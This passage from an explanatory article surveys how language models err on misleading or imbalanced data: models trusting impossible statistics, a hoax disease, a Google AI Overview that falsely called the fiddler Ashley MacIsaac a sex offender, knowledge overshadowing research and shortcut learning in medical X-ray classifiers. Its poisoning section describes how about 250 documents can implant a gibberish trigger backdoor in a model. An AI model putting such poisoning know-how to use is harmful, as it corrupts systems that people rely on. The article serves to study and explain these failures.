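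The models did much better when they saw the claim by itself and were told to review the statistics. All six identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of reviews. They were less reliable on the other flaws. No model identified an impossible p-value in the advertising scenario in more than 23% of reviews, and GPT-5.4 caught an implausibly high correlation in the disease scenario in only 20%. The models also criticised every valid claim under these instructions, so the researchers counted a success only when the model named the specific flaw.

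In the group chat, this ability made little difference. Adding impossible statistics to a plausible method gained the dissenter about 74% as much extra influence as adding valid ones. The models named the dissenter as the source they would rely on most 76% to 100% of the time when it gave impossible statistics, and 7% to 36% of the time when it gave no support for its figure. Jargon from the wrong field gained it little influence on the models' estimates. So the models distinguished a suitable method from an unsuitable one, but they did not check the numbers against the method.

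In the five models whose reasoning was visible, that reasoning expressed doubt about the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of answers in the retention scenario and at most 6.3% in the other two scenarios. When the models expressed doubt, they still endorsed the source about half the time or more.

Pradhan and Goley then examined the two open models with probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a property from a model's internal activity. They trained each probe in one scenario and tested it in another, scoring it on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A probe for whether the method was suitable scored 0.83 in the Qwen model and 0.92 in the OLMo model. Probes for whether the statistics were possible averaged 0.87 and 0.88 when the claim stood alone, but 0.52 and 0.56 in the group chat. The part of the network the researchers examined largely lacked the information the models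 needed, at least in a form that a simple classifier could find.

Telling the models to think critically had almost no effect. The researchers also tried a checklist of the exact statistical flaws to look for, which no ordinary user could have written in advance. The table shows the dissenter's weight before and after they added the checklist.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
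|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley describe the outcome as blanket scepticism, because every model that gave noticeably less weight to the impossible statistics also gave less to the valid ones. That description seems slightly too strong for GPT-5.4, whose weight for valid statistics barely moved. The gap between the weights for valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. But Qwen and OLMo gave the impossible statistics more weight after the checklist than before, so the instructions made their mistake worse.

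The bixonimania preprints contain the same sort of material: a conventional method section, p-values below 0.001, and a table that contradicts the claim of random assignment. The comparison is limited because the models in the experiment chose between rival estimates, whereas the chatbots in April 2024 had no rival account of bixonimania. If anything, a model may be less likely to check a paper's numbers when it has nothing to compare the paper against.

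### How little false training text is enough

One retrieved page can change a model's answer immediately. Changing the answer through training takes more text, though two experiments suggest the amount is small compared with the whole training corpus.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025) describes the effects of replacing a small part of a model's training text with medical misinformation. In one test, Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, which increased the model's harmful output by 4.8%. The altered models scored as well as unaltered ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the harm.

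Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked whether the number of poisoned documents needed to implant an unwanted behaviour grows with the size of the corpus. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, with proportionally more clean text for the larger models. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For this behaviour, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus.

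The experiment with 250 documents made models produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase, which doesn't show that 250 documents can teach a model any false claim. Like "vegetative electron microscopy", the trigger phrase is so rare in ordinary text that those documents had almost no competition. By contrast, the corpus already contains a great deal of accurate writing about vaccines. If models match the frequencies in their training data, false statements about vaccines would probably have to make up a noticeable share of the training text on the subject before a model repeated them.

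Bixonimania is more like the trigger phrase because it is a new word, and before April 2026 hardly anything online contradicted the team's account of it. But only about five documents are known, far fewer than 250, and learning a disease's symptoms, cause and prevalence is probably harder than learning to produce gibberish. According to *Believe It or Not*, implanting a false claim by further training usually takes thousands of documents. Copies on other websites would raise the count for bixonimania, but probably not by enough to close the gap. Some model may have learned the disease from these pages, but none of the recorded answers requires that explanation.

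### The developers' reply

In response to the *Nature* report, a Google spokesperson quoted in the Argentine newspaper *La Nación* (2026) said that the company had always been open about the limitations of generative AI and that Gemini recommends consulting professionals on medical questions. OpenAI responded that its technology had got "better at providing safe, accurate medical information", according to Tangermann.

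ChatGPT's answers only partly support OpenAI's position. In March 2026, before the report came out, ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", a clear improvement on 2024. A few days later, it said that the disease was real. Random sampling, different search results or a model update could have caused the change, and two answers are too few to tell which.

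Other chatbots became more cautious but were still wrong. La Nación reports that Copilot later described bixonimania as not yet a widely recognised diagnosis, and that Perplexity suggested it was an "emerging term". Both answers present an invented disease as one that medicine has yet to confirm. The *Cureus* article also used the word "emerging", but the word is too common to prove that Perplexity was drawing on the article.

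The statistics experiment is a broader test of the claim that newer models do better, because it includes two models much more recent than those of 2024. In the group chat, GPT-5.4 picked the source with impossible statistics as the most credible 98% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 84% of the time. When given the checklist, however, both separated valid from impossible statistics better than the two open models did. Newer models seem to have more of the necessary skill but not to use it unless told exactly what to check. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and these results may not hold for them.

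Asking today's chatbots about bixonimania would no longer show whether their judgement has improved. The hoax now has news coverage and an encyclopedia entry, so a model can answer correctly by repeating the correction, even if its judgement is no better than it was in 2024. A fair test would involve using a new invented disease that no news story has exposed, and asking each model the same questions with web search on and off.

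## A musician confused with a convicted man of the same surname

The false claims about bixonimania came from fabricated documents, but a model can also produce a false claim from accurate ones by attaching a fact about one person to another. In December 2025, a Google search summary described the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a convicted sex offender. He has no such convictions, and he says the convictions belong to another man with the same last name.

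### The cancelled concert

The summary was an AI Overview, the machine-written text that often appears at the top of Google's search results. MacIsaac, who is from Cape Breton in Nova Scotia, learned of it when the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, confronted him with it and cancelled the concert he was due to play there on 19 December. By his account in *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (The Canadian Press, 2025), the summary listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring, assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor, and included a claim that he was on the national sex offender registry.

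The First Nation soon apologised in public. In *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*, Godin quotes the chief and council, who blamed "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search". The cancellation and its cause are therefore well established. The news reports paraphrase the summary instead of reproducing it, so its details depend on MacIsaac's account, as does the identity of the other man, whom he places in Newfoundland.

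According to a later report on the website of CKOM, a Canadian radio station, Google Canada said in December that it often changes its AI summaries to provide the most "helpful" information, and that when they misinterpret online content, it uses the mistakes to improve the system. MacIsaac said in December that Google had apologised, but in his later lawsuit he said that the company had neither apologised nor contacted him.

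MacIsaac filed that lawsuit in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026, seeking $1.5 million. He argued that the AI Overview was defectively designed and that Google knew, or should have known, that it could return false information. According to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*, he also argued that Google was liable for "foreseeable republication", which in defamation law means other people predictably repeating a claim. MacIsaac ended the case on 29 July 2026 with a notice of discontinuance that gave no reason. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that no court tested his claims.

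Other cases have gone further in court. A Munich court found that AI Overviews had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, a ruling Google disputes (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). In Illinois, a federal judge has let part of a lawsuit by James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, proceed against Google. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists his unproven allegations, including that an AI Overview stated he was serving life for the murders of three women. The television drama *Black Bird* is about Keene and a suspected killer he met in prison, so the AI Overview may also have confused two people, who in this case appear in the same articles.

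### Two true statements and a false one

To produce an AI Overview, Google's software retrieves web pages that match the search, and a language model writes a summary based on them. Either step can mix up two people.

Consider two invented men, a violinist called Tom Carrow and an accountant called Neil Carrow. A newspaper reports Neil's trial for fraud, giving his full name in the opening sentence and only his surname after that. Someone then searches for Tom. The search step might return a passage from the middle of the trial report, because the surname matches, along with a concert review. The model receives two true statements:

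- "Tom Carrow is a violinist."
- "Carrow pleaded guilty to fraud."

If the model treats the two newspapers' statements as being about one man, it will write that the violinist Tom Carrow pleaded guilty to fraud. Neither newspaper made a mistake, and a fact-checker who looked up each statement separately would find support for both.

Something like this may have happened to MacIsaac. He says that Google took the content from online articles about the other man, and Google's remark about misinterpreted content fits that account. But nobody outside Google has published the passages that the model received. Those passages may have lacked the other man's first name, or the model may have had both full names and merged the two men anyway. Better search could fix only the first of these faults.

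### When a common association hides a detail

Researchers have a name for the second fault. Overshadowing occurs when a common association suppresses a rarer detail in the question, so that the model answers as if the detail were absent. In symbols, a question contains two conditions, A and B, and the model's probability for an answer y satisfies

p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

The left side is the probability given both conditions, and the right side is the probability given A alone. If the two probabilities are nearly equal when B should change the answer, A has overshadowed B.

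Suppose a training corpus contains 950 passages about Tom Carrow, born in Derby, and 50 about Neil Carrow, born in Cardiff. A user asks where Neil Carrow, the accountant, was born. A is the surname and B is "Neil, the accountant". Given only the surname, a model that matches training frequencies would put 95% on Derby and 5% on Cardiff, which is sensible for such a vague question. The full question identifies Neil, so the model should answer Cardiff with near certainty, but a model with complete overshadowing would still put 95% on Derby.

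Real models may fall between these two extremes. A weighted average of the two gives a rough picture, where a weight of 1 means the model relies on the surname alone and a weight of 0 means it makes full use of the detail.

| Weight on the surname alone | Derby (wrong) | Cardiff (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.6 | 57% | 43% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% |

Under greedy decoding, the answer flips from Cardiff to Derby at a weight of about 0.53. A small change in how much the model uses the first name can therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one.

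Cross-entropy does penalise overshadowing, because the lowest-loss prediction uses the first name, but the penalty is small when one person is much rarer than the other. At the point where the birthplace appears, a model that ignores the first name has an average loss of 0.64 if Tom's passages outnumber Neil's by 2 to 1. The loss is 0.20 at 19 to 1, as in this example, and 0.06 at 100 to 1. A model that uses the first name has a loss near zero in every case, so learning to tell the two men apart reduces the loss less as the imbalance grows.

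Overshadowing of this kind doesn't fully explain the MacIsaac case. It would cause questions about the obscure man to produce facts about the famous one, but the AI Overview attached the obscure man's record to a well-known musician. Without the prompt, we can only guess why, but the retrieved pages may have been mostly about a man named MacIsaac and his crimes. The more common association within the prompt would then be between the surname and the convictions, and the model would neglect the first name "Ashley".

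### Tests with controlled data

The idea comes from *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). "Hallucination" usually means fluent but false output, and an "amalgamated" hallucination combines pieces of true statements.

They began with an OLMo model because its training data is public. When they asked it for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. When they asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Albert Einstein. By their count, affirmative statements outnumbered negative ones in the relevant training data by 11,365 to 7,265. That ratio is less than 2 to 1, so this kind of error can occur without an extreme imbalance.

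To show that imbalance causes the errors, the researchers fine-tuned five models on invented facts. One task concerned the dates of events, and every date was in the future so that no model could have learned it earlier. In each training set, one kind of statement outnumbered a similar but rarer kind by between 10 and 100 to 1. They then calculated a relative hallucination rate:

R = (how often the rare question gets the common answer) / (how often the common question gets the common answer)

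Without the division, a model that had learned nothing would appear free of overshadowing, because it would seldom give the common answer to either question.

| Model | Dates, 10:1 | Dates, 100:1 | Locations, 10:1 | Locations, 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 45.7% | 70.5% | 51.2% | 74.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 36.6% | 59.4% | 49.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 24.0% | 45.9% | 28.8% | 76.0% |
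| Phi-2, 2.8 billion | 23.1% | 50.1% | 32.6% | 67.9% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 16.5% | 26.3% | 30.4% | 60.0% |

The rate rose with the imbalance for every model. Questions containing "not" were harder still, and Llama 2 reached 72.7% on them at an imbalance of only 10 to 1. The training statements were all correct and consistent with one another, but the models failed to keep similar ones apart.

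A follow-up by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, tried to predict the error rate in advance. Natural language has too many ways of expressing the same fact for anyone to count them exactly, so the researchers trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens. They changed one of three quantities at a time:

- Relative popularity, P, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones.
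- Relative length, L, is the length of the shared wording plus the distinguishing detail, divided by the length of the detail. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the detail "singer" is one word out of seven, so L is 7. One model completed this sentence with Kim Jong Un, the country's leader.
- Model size, S, is the number of weights.

The error rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity. For popularity, the formula is

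R(P) = α log(P / P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. The formulas for L and S have the same form. On a logarithmic scale equal ratios count equally, so going from 2:1 to 10:1 adds as much to the error rate as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The researchers then used these formulas to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary language. The predictions were off by 8.0% of the true rate on average, for example 54% when the true figure was 50%. The pattern can only hold over a limited range, because a logarithm keeps growing and an error rate can't. In the 2024 tests on random sequences, two models had already reached 100% at an imbalance of 100 to 1.

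An informal test of GPT-4o illustrates the effect of prompt length. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat in a sealed box has an even chance of being alive when someone opens it. The researchers asked about a cat that was dead from the start. GPT-4o correctly gave it a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short, but 50% when the prompt described the whole apparatus. Both prompts included the word "dead", but the longer one surrounded it with much more of the familiar text.

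The evidence on model size is weaker. The larger models in the table above also come from different families with different training data, so size is not the only difference. The 2024 tests on random sequences included five Pythia models trained on the same data. Their average rate across the four imbalances was 77.3% for the smallest model, about 78.5% for the three in between, and 82.1% for the largest, but at 100 to 1 the smallest model did worse than the largest. The 2025 experiments show a clearer upward trend, which the researchers attribute to larger models compressing their training data more efficiently and merging rare statements into common patterns.

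Larger models usually retain more rare text, which might be why GPT-3 produced "vegetative electron microscopy" and GPT-2 did not. This is compatible with the finding above if retention depends on whether rare text competes with similar common text. Every rare statement in these experiments closely resembled a common one, whereas no common phrase began the same way as the nonsense phrase and ended differently.

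Zhang and colleagues also analyse overshadowing theoretically as a form of overgeneralisation. They derive an upper limit on a model's error on the common statements, and show that this limit falls as those statements become more numerous and their shared wording becomes longer. Overshadowing increases under the same conditions. However, the limit doesn't apply to the rare statements, so the argument shows that the two trends occur together, not that one causes the other.

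### Subtracting the common answer

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose needs no further training. It changes how the software chooses each token, and the 2025 version is called CoDA. It works as follows:

1. Hide one part of the question at a time and record the model's new probabilities.
2. If hiding a detail barely changes the probabilities, or leaves them leaning towards the same common answer, treat that detail as overshadowed.
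3. For each plausible next token, subtract the logarithm of its probability without the detail from the logarithm of its probability with the detail.
4. Choose the token with the highest result.

Take the row of the Carrow table with a weight of 0.6. With the full question, the model gives Derby 57% and Cardiff 43%, so it would normally answer Derby. Without "Neil, the accountant", it gives Derby 95% and Cardiff 5%. The scores are

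Derby: ln(0.57 / 0.95) = −0.51

Cardiff: ln(0.43 / 0.05) = 2.15

The method chooses Cardiff because the detail made it much more likely, even though another answer was still more probable. Step 3 considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability, since otherwise an absurd answer could be chosen just because its probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million.

Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights. CoDA raised the share of correct answers from 41.4% to 65.0% on questions about dates, and from 20.8% to 46.8% on random sequences. Asking the model to reason step by step slightly lowered the score on dates, from 41.4% to 40.4%. The gains from CoDA are large, but the model still got about a third of the date questions wrong.

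When overshadowing is complete, the probabilities are the same with and without the detail, so every score is ln 1 = 0 and CoDA's subtraction has nothing to amplify. This may be one reason the researchers found that CoDA helped less as the imbalance grew. The method also needs the model's token probabilities and extra runs for the hidden parts, so an ordinary user of a search engine or chatbot can't apply it.

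### Pairs of similar scientists

The models in these experiments are small and old by current standards. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) tests newer ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The test is designed to show whether a model that confuses two people lacks the facts or has them but fails to use them.

The researchers collected scientists' profiles linked to Wikipedia, removed the names, and looked for pairs whose remaining details were very similar. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fitted both people, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. One of their illustrations describes a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity. The choices are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and a model that overlooks "did not" will pick Einstein.

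There were 2,925 questions, and the models had no web access. One version of the prompt gave only the two names, and another included both profiles. The researchers also asked two separate questions about each deciding fact to check whether the model knew how it applied to each scientist. The last column of the table gives the share of names-only errors in which the model had answered both separate questions correctly.

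| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, with profiles | Share of errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, low reasoning effort | 23.90% | 0.17% | 60.66% |
| Claude, high | 6.22% | 0% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek, no reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 10.56% | 0% | 45.31% |
| Gemini, low | 2.50% | 0% | 78.08% |
| Gemini, high | 3.15% | 0% | 80.43% |
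| GPT, low | 11.76% | 0% | 57.56% |
| GPT, high | 10.26% | 0% | 53.00% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so most of these models did well. Gemini's lead may partly reflect its role in writing the questions. More importantly, the last column shows that in six of the eight settings, more than half the errors were about facts the model could state correctly when asked directly. With low effort, Claude answered both factual questions correctly for 76.34% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 18.99% of those cases. Extra reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal but GPT only slightly.

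So newer models still fail to use details they have learned, as overshadowing would predict. But a simple preference for famous names doesn't explain their errors. Hu, Tong and colleagues scored each scientist's fame from the views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page. Every model erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. GPT's error rate with high effort was 8.20% in those cases and 13.52% in the rest. A likely reason is that models have learned more about famous scientists, which makes them easier to rule out.

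This does not refute Zhang and colleagues, who measure popularity by counting competing statements with the same wording, not by how well known a person is. Hu, Tong and colleagues suggest that the interference comes from particular associations, such as the link between a scientist and an award or institution. They could not check this against the training data, which is not public. They also give a mathematical argument that a frequent association will win, but it assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidates. That amounts to assuming overshadowing, so the argument derives its consequences without explaining why it occurs.

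The scientists in each pair have different names, so the test covers confusion between people with similar careers, not shared surnames. Its results are still relevant to search summaries, because confusion almost disappeared when the prompt contained a separate, labelled profile for each person. Retrieval can therefore prevent this kind of error if the documents make clear which person they are about, which a passage containing only a surname doesn't do.

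A second set of 500 questions placed the deciding detail in the prompt, which is closer to the original definition of overshadowing. In the researchers' standard example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because people usually walk short distances, even though the person needs to bring the car to have it washed. On such everyday choices, error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. The researchers designed the questions as traps, so these rates do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

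The researchers also tried to detect the wrong answers about scientists automatically, using a smaller Llama model. Methods that look for uncertainty, such as by checking whether repeated answers disagree, scored between 0.53 and 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Methods based on the model's internal activity scored at most 0.66. A program that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles scored 0.987, but using it requires knowing which two people the model might be confusing and having reliable information about both.

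### Writing out what a model knows

Another approach is to extract a model's knowledge as a table and look for people, places or things that the model has mixed up. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) did this in August 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each row of the table is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich".

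The extraction started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The software queried GPT-5.1 for facts about him, then about everything named in the answers, and so on. When a name comes up again, it is hard to decide whether it refers to something already in the table. In the triple about the actor Amalric, "Munich" is a 2005 film, but the table may already contain the city. Language models learn from text, where names have no identification numbers. The experiments by Zucchet and colleagues avoided this problem because each imaginary person had a unique name.

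The researchers gave every entity, meaning every distinct person, place or thing, an identification number and a short description. For each new mention, the software went through three steps:

1. It found the five existing entries with the most similar names. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, read their descriptions and the triple in which the new name had appeared, and decided whether any of them matched.
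2. If none matched, GPT-5.1 wrote a description of the new entity based on that triple.
3. GPT-5-mini compared this description with those of existing entities that had exactly the same name, in case the first step had missed one.

When the software later prompted GPT-5.1 for facts about the entity, it included the description to make clear whether the entity was Munich the city or *Munich* the film.

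This process can falsely merge two entities into one, as the AI Overview apparently did with the two men. It can also falsely split one entity into two, for example by listing "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region" separately. The researchers checked 100 cases of each type by hand.

| Decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| Merging two mentions with the same name | 98% |
| Merging two mentions with different names | 91% |
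| Keeping apart two entities with the same name | 100% |
| Having no duplicate under a different name | 95% |

The finished table has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities, and cost $6,992 in model fees. The researchers compared this method with identifying entities by name alone, which would confuse 131,990 entities that share 41,275 names, or about three per name. It would also list 365 members of the eurozone, while the full method lists 30 and the true number is 21. The full method kept apart 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", each at a different university.

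The software had made about 5.7 million merges before the table was complete. If 2% were wrong, there would be 114,000 false merges. A sample of 100 is too small to estimate the error rate precisely. The check for duplicates also covered only similar names, so it would miss a person listed under two very different names.

These results measure how well the whole process keeps entities apart, with GPT-5-mini making most of the decisions. They don't measure how often GPT-5.1 itself confuses two people. If GPT-5.1 gave the accountant Neil Carrow the violinist's birthplace, the table could still list the two men correctly as separate people but contain a false triple. The researchers also checked a sample of 200 triples for accuracy, and found web evidence for 94.5% and against 2.0%. They did not report how many of the false triples were true of somebody else with a similar name, which would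 reveal overshadowing.

The descriptions also make the task easier than an ordinary search. The software always gave GPT-5.1 a description that identified the right Munich, but a user who searches for a person's name usually gives no description. The table also covers only parametric knowledge, and no table of this kind would show an error that came from retrieved pages, such as an AI Overview attributing one man's convictions to another.

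## Medical images pooled from different hospitals

A model trained to diagnose a disease from several hospitals' X-rays may instead learn to recognise which hospital took each image, if most of the sick patients came from one hospital. A feature like this, which predicts the answer in the training data for an irrelevant reason, is called a shortcut. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives several examples, including pen marks on photographs of skin lesions. In X-rays of collapsed lungs, the shortcut can be a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

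Every image in such a dataset can be genuine and every diagnosis correct. The trouble comes from which hospital contributed which patients.

### Two hospitals and a third

Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays to a pool, and 900 of A's images but only 100 of B's come from sick patients. Each hospital puts its own small mark in the corner of its images. A classifier that labels every image with A's mark "sick" and every image with B's mark "healthy" is right on 900 images from each hospital, or 90% of the pool.

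At a third hospital, C, half the patients are sick and the images have neither mark. The classifier has nothing to go on. Whether it calls everyone sick, calls everyone healthy or guesses, it will be right about 50% of the time. Compare it with a classifier that uses only the lungs and is right for 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones at any hospital:

| Classifier | Pool of A and B | Hospital C |
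|---|---|---|
| Uses only the mark | 90% | 50% |
| Uses only the lungs | 80% | 80% |

A developer who chose between them on the pooled score would pick the wrong one.

Using both kinds of evidence doesn't necessarily help. At hospital A, the odds that a patient is sick are 9 to 1 before anyone examines the lungs. Healthy-looking lungs are four times as common in healthy patients as in sick ones, so they reduce the odds to 9 to 4, which is still a 69% chance of illness. The most accurate answer at A is therefore "sick" whatever the lungs look like, and at B it is always "healthy". The lungs' appearance would change the answer only if it indicated the patient's condition correctly more than 90% of the time.

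Using the lungs does lower a model's cross-entropy loss somewhat, because the best estimate of the probability of disease at A ranges from 69% for healthy-looking lungs to 97% for sick-looking ones. But if A had supplied only sick patients and B only healthy ones, a model could reduce the loss to zero using the mark alone, and learning about the disease would not lower it further.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

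In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays pooled from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled their images also counted cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

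The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

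The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. When all the images come from one hospital, recognizing the hospital can't help separate sick patients from healthy ones, so the higher pooled score probably came from telling the two hospitals apart. Developers can make this comparison without images from a third hospital.

The pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, while networks trained on one hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756, so pooling did not obviously harm performance elsewhere. However, Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the margins of error were wide. The clearer problem was that the internal test made the pooled network appear much better than it was.

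To check whether the imbalance was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training pools of equal size. Each had the same overall rate of pneumonia, but the pneumonia cases were divided differently between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
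| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced pool gave the worst internal result and the best external one. Imbalance in either direction improved the internal result by a large amount. It also worsened the external result, though the exact size of that decline is uncertain because there were few Indiana cases.

### The COVID-19 collections

When the pandemic began, few hospitals had many X-rays of COVID-19 patients to share, so researchers turned to public collections. One of these, on GitHub, gathered images from scientific papers and other online sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, count 408 X-rays from 262 patients in that collection. Developers added X-rays of patients without the disease from elsewhere, often from an NIH collection of 112,120 images. As a result, all the positive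 cases came from one source and all the negative cases from another. DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding, because any systematic difference between the sources also distinguishes patients with COVID-19 from those without it.

Some differences between the pooled sources were obvious. A 2021 systematic review found that 16 of the 62 studies it examined in detail had used a collection of pneumonia images from children aged one to five as a comparison group. A model can do well at distinguishing these children from adults with COVID-19 by recognising a child's chest.

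The review covered models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. It found 2,212 studies from January to early October 2020, of which 415 passed the first screening and 62 were documented well enough to assess in detail. None of the 62 described a model fit for clinical use. The reviewers judged 55 to have a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and 48 tested their models only on data from the sources used to develop them.

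The reviewers also warned about "Frankenstein datasets", which people assemble from other datasets and redistribute under a new name. The creators of one such dataset combined several collections without realising that one of them already contained another, so the merged dataset included duplicate images. Such duplicates can end up in both the training data and the test data. One study in the review reported an external test on a dataset that included two of the collections used to train its model.

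DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt the typical COVID-19 classifier and tested it on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, where it lost half its predictive performance. They then trained new models on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. These models also did well on images from their own sources and poorly on outside ones. The negative cases all came from one hospital, the positive cases from several, and the two collections dated from different periods.

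Simpler networks failed in the same way, so the model's complexity did not cause the failure. The researchers also considered whether the Spanish test images were harder to classify, since some patients with a positive laboratory test have normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when they counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told his department at the University of Washington, the Allen School (2021), that doctors probably used them in the clinic rarely, if at all, because they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had installed at least one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

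### Finding a shortcut

The most direct check is to test a model on images from a hospital left out of training, which exposed the problem in both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 models. This check works only if the shortcut fails at the new hospital. Chest drains, for example, are likely to accompany collapsed lungs wherever doctors treat them. A model that detects the drain could pass tests at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning were similar in their two datasets, so shortcuts accounted for part of the models' performance even on the outside test.

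Another check is to hide the part of the image that should matter. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on what was left. Their results were similar to those of published studies that used whole images. According to the systematic review, classifiers using only the remaining borders identified an image's source collection with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.9997, and COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68. A good score on images without lungs is strong evidence of a shortcut, but a poor score is weaker evidence against one, because features such as sharpness and contrast also affect the lung area.

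Researchers can also train a model to predict the source directly. Zech and colleagues trained a network that correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Some of the clues were obvious, such as the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. But cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

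Even the images from one hospital contained this kind of signal. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital had stored the emergency images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only after going through the images by hand. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

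If a model can predict an image's source, a shortcut is available, but a diagnostic model may not use it. To test whether one did, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between X-rays of a COVID-19 patient and an uninfected patient. The model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in X-rays of COVID-19 patients, raised the odds about 700-fold.

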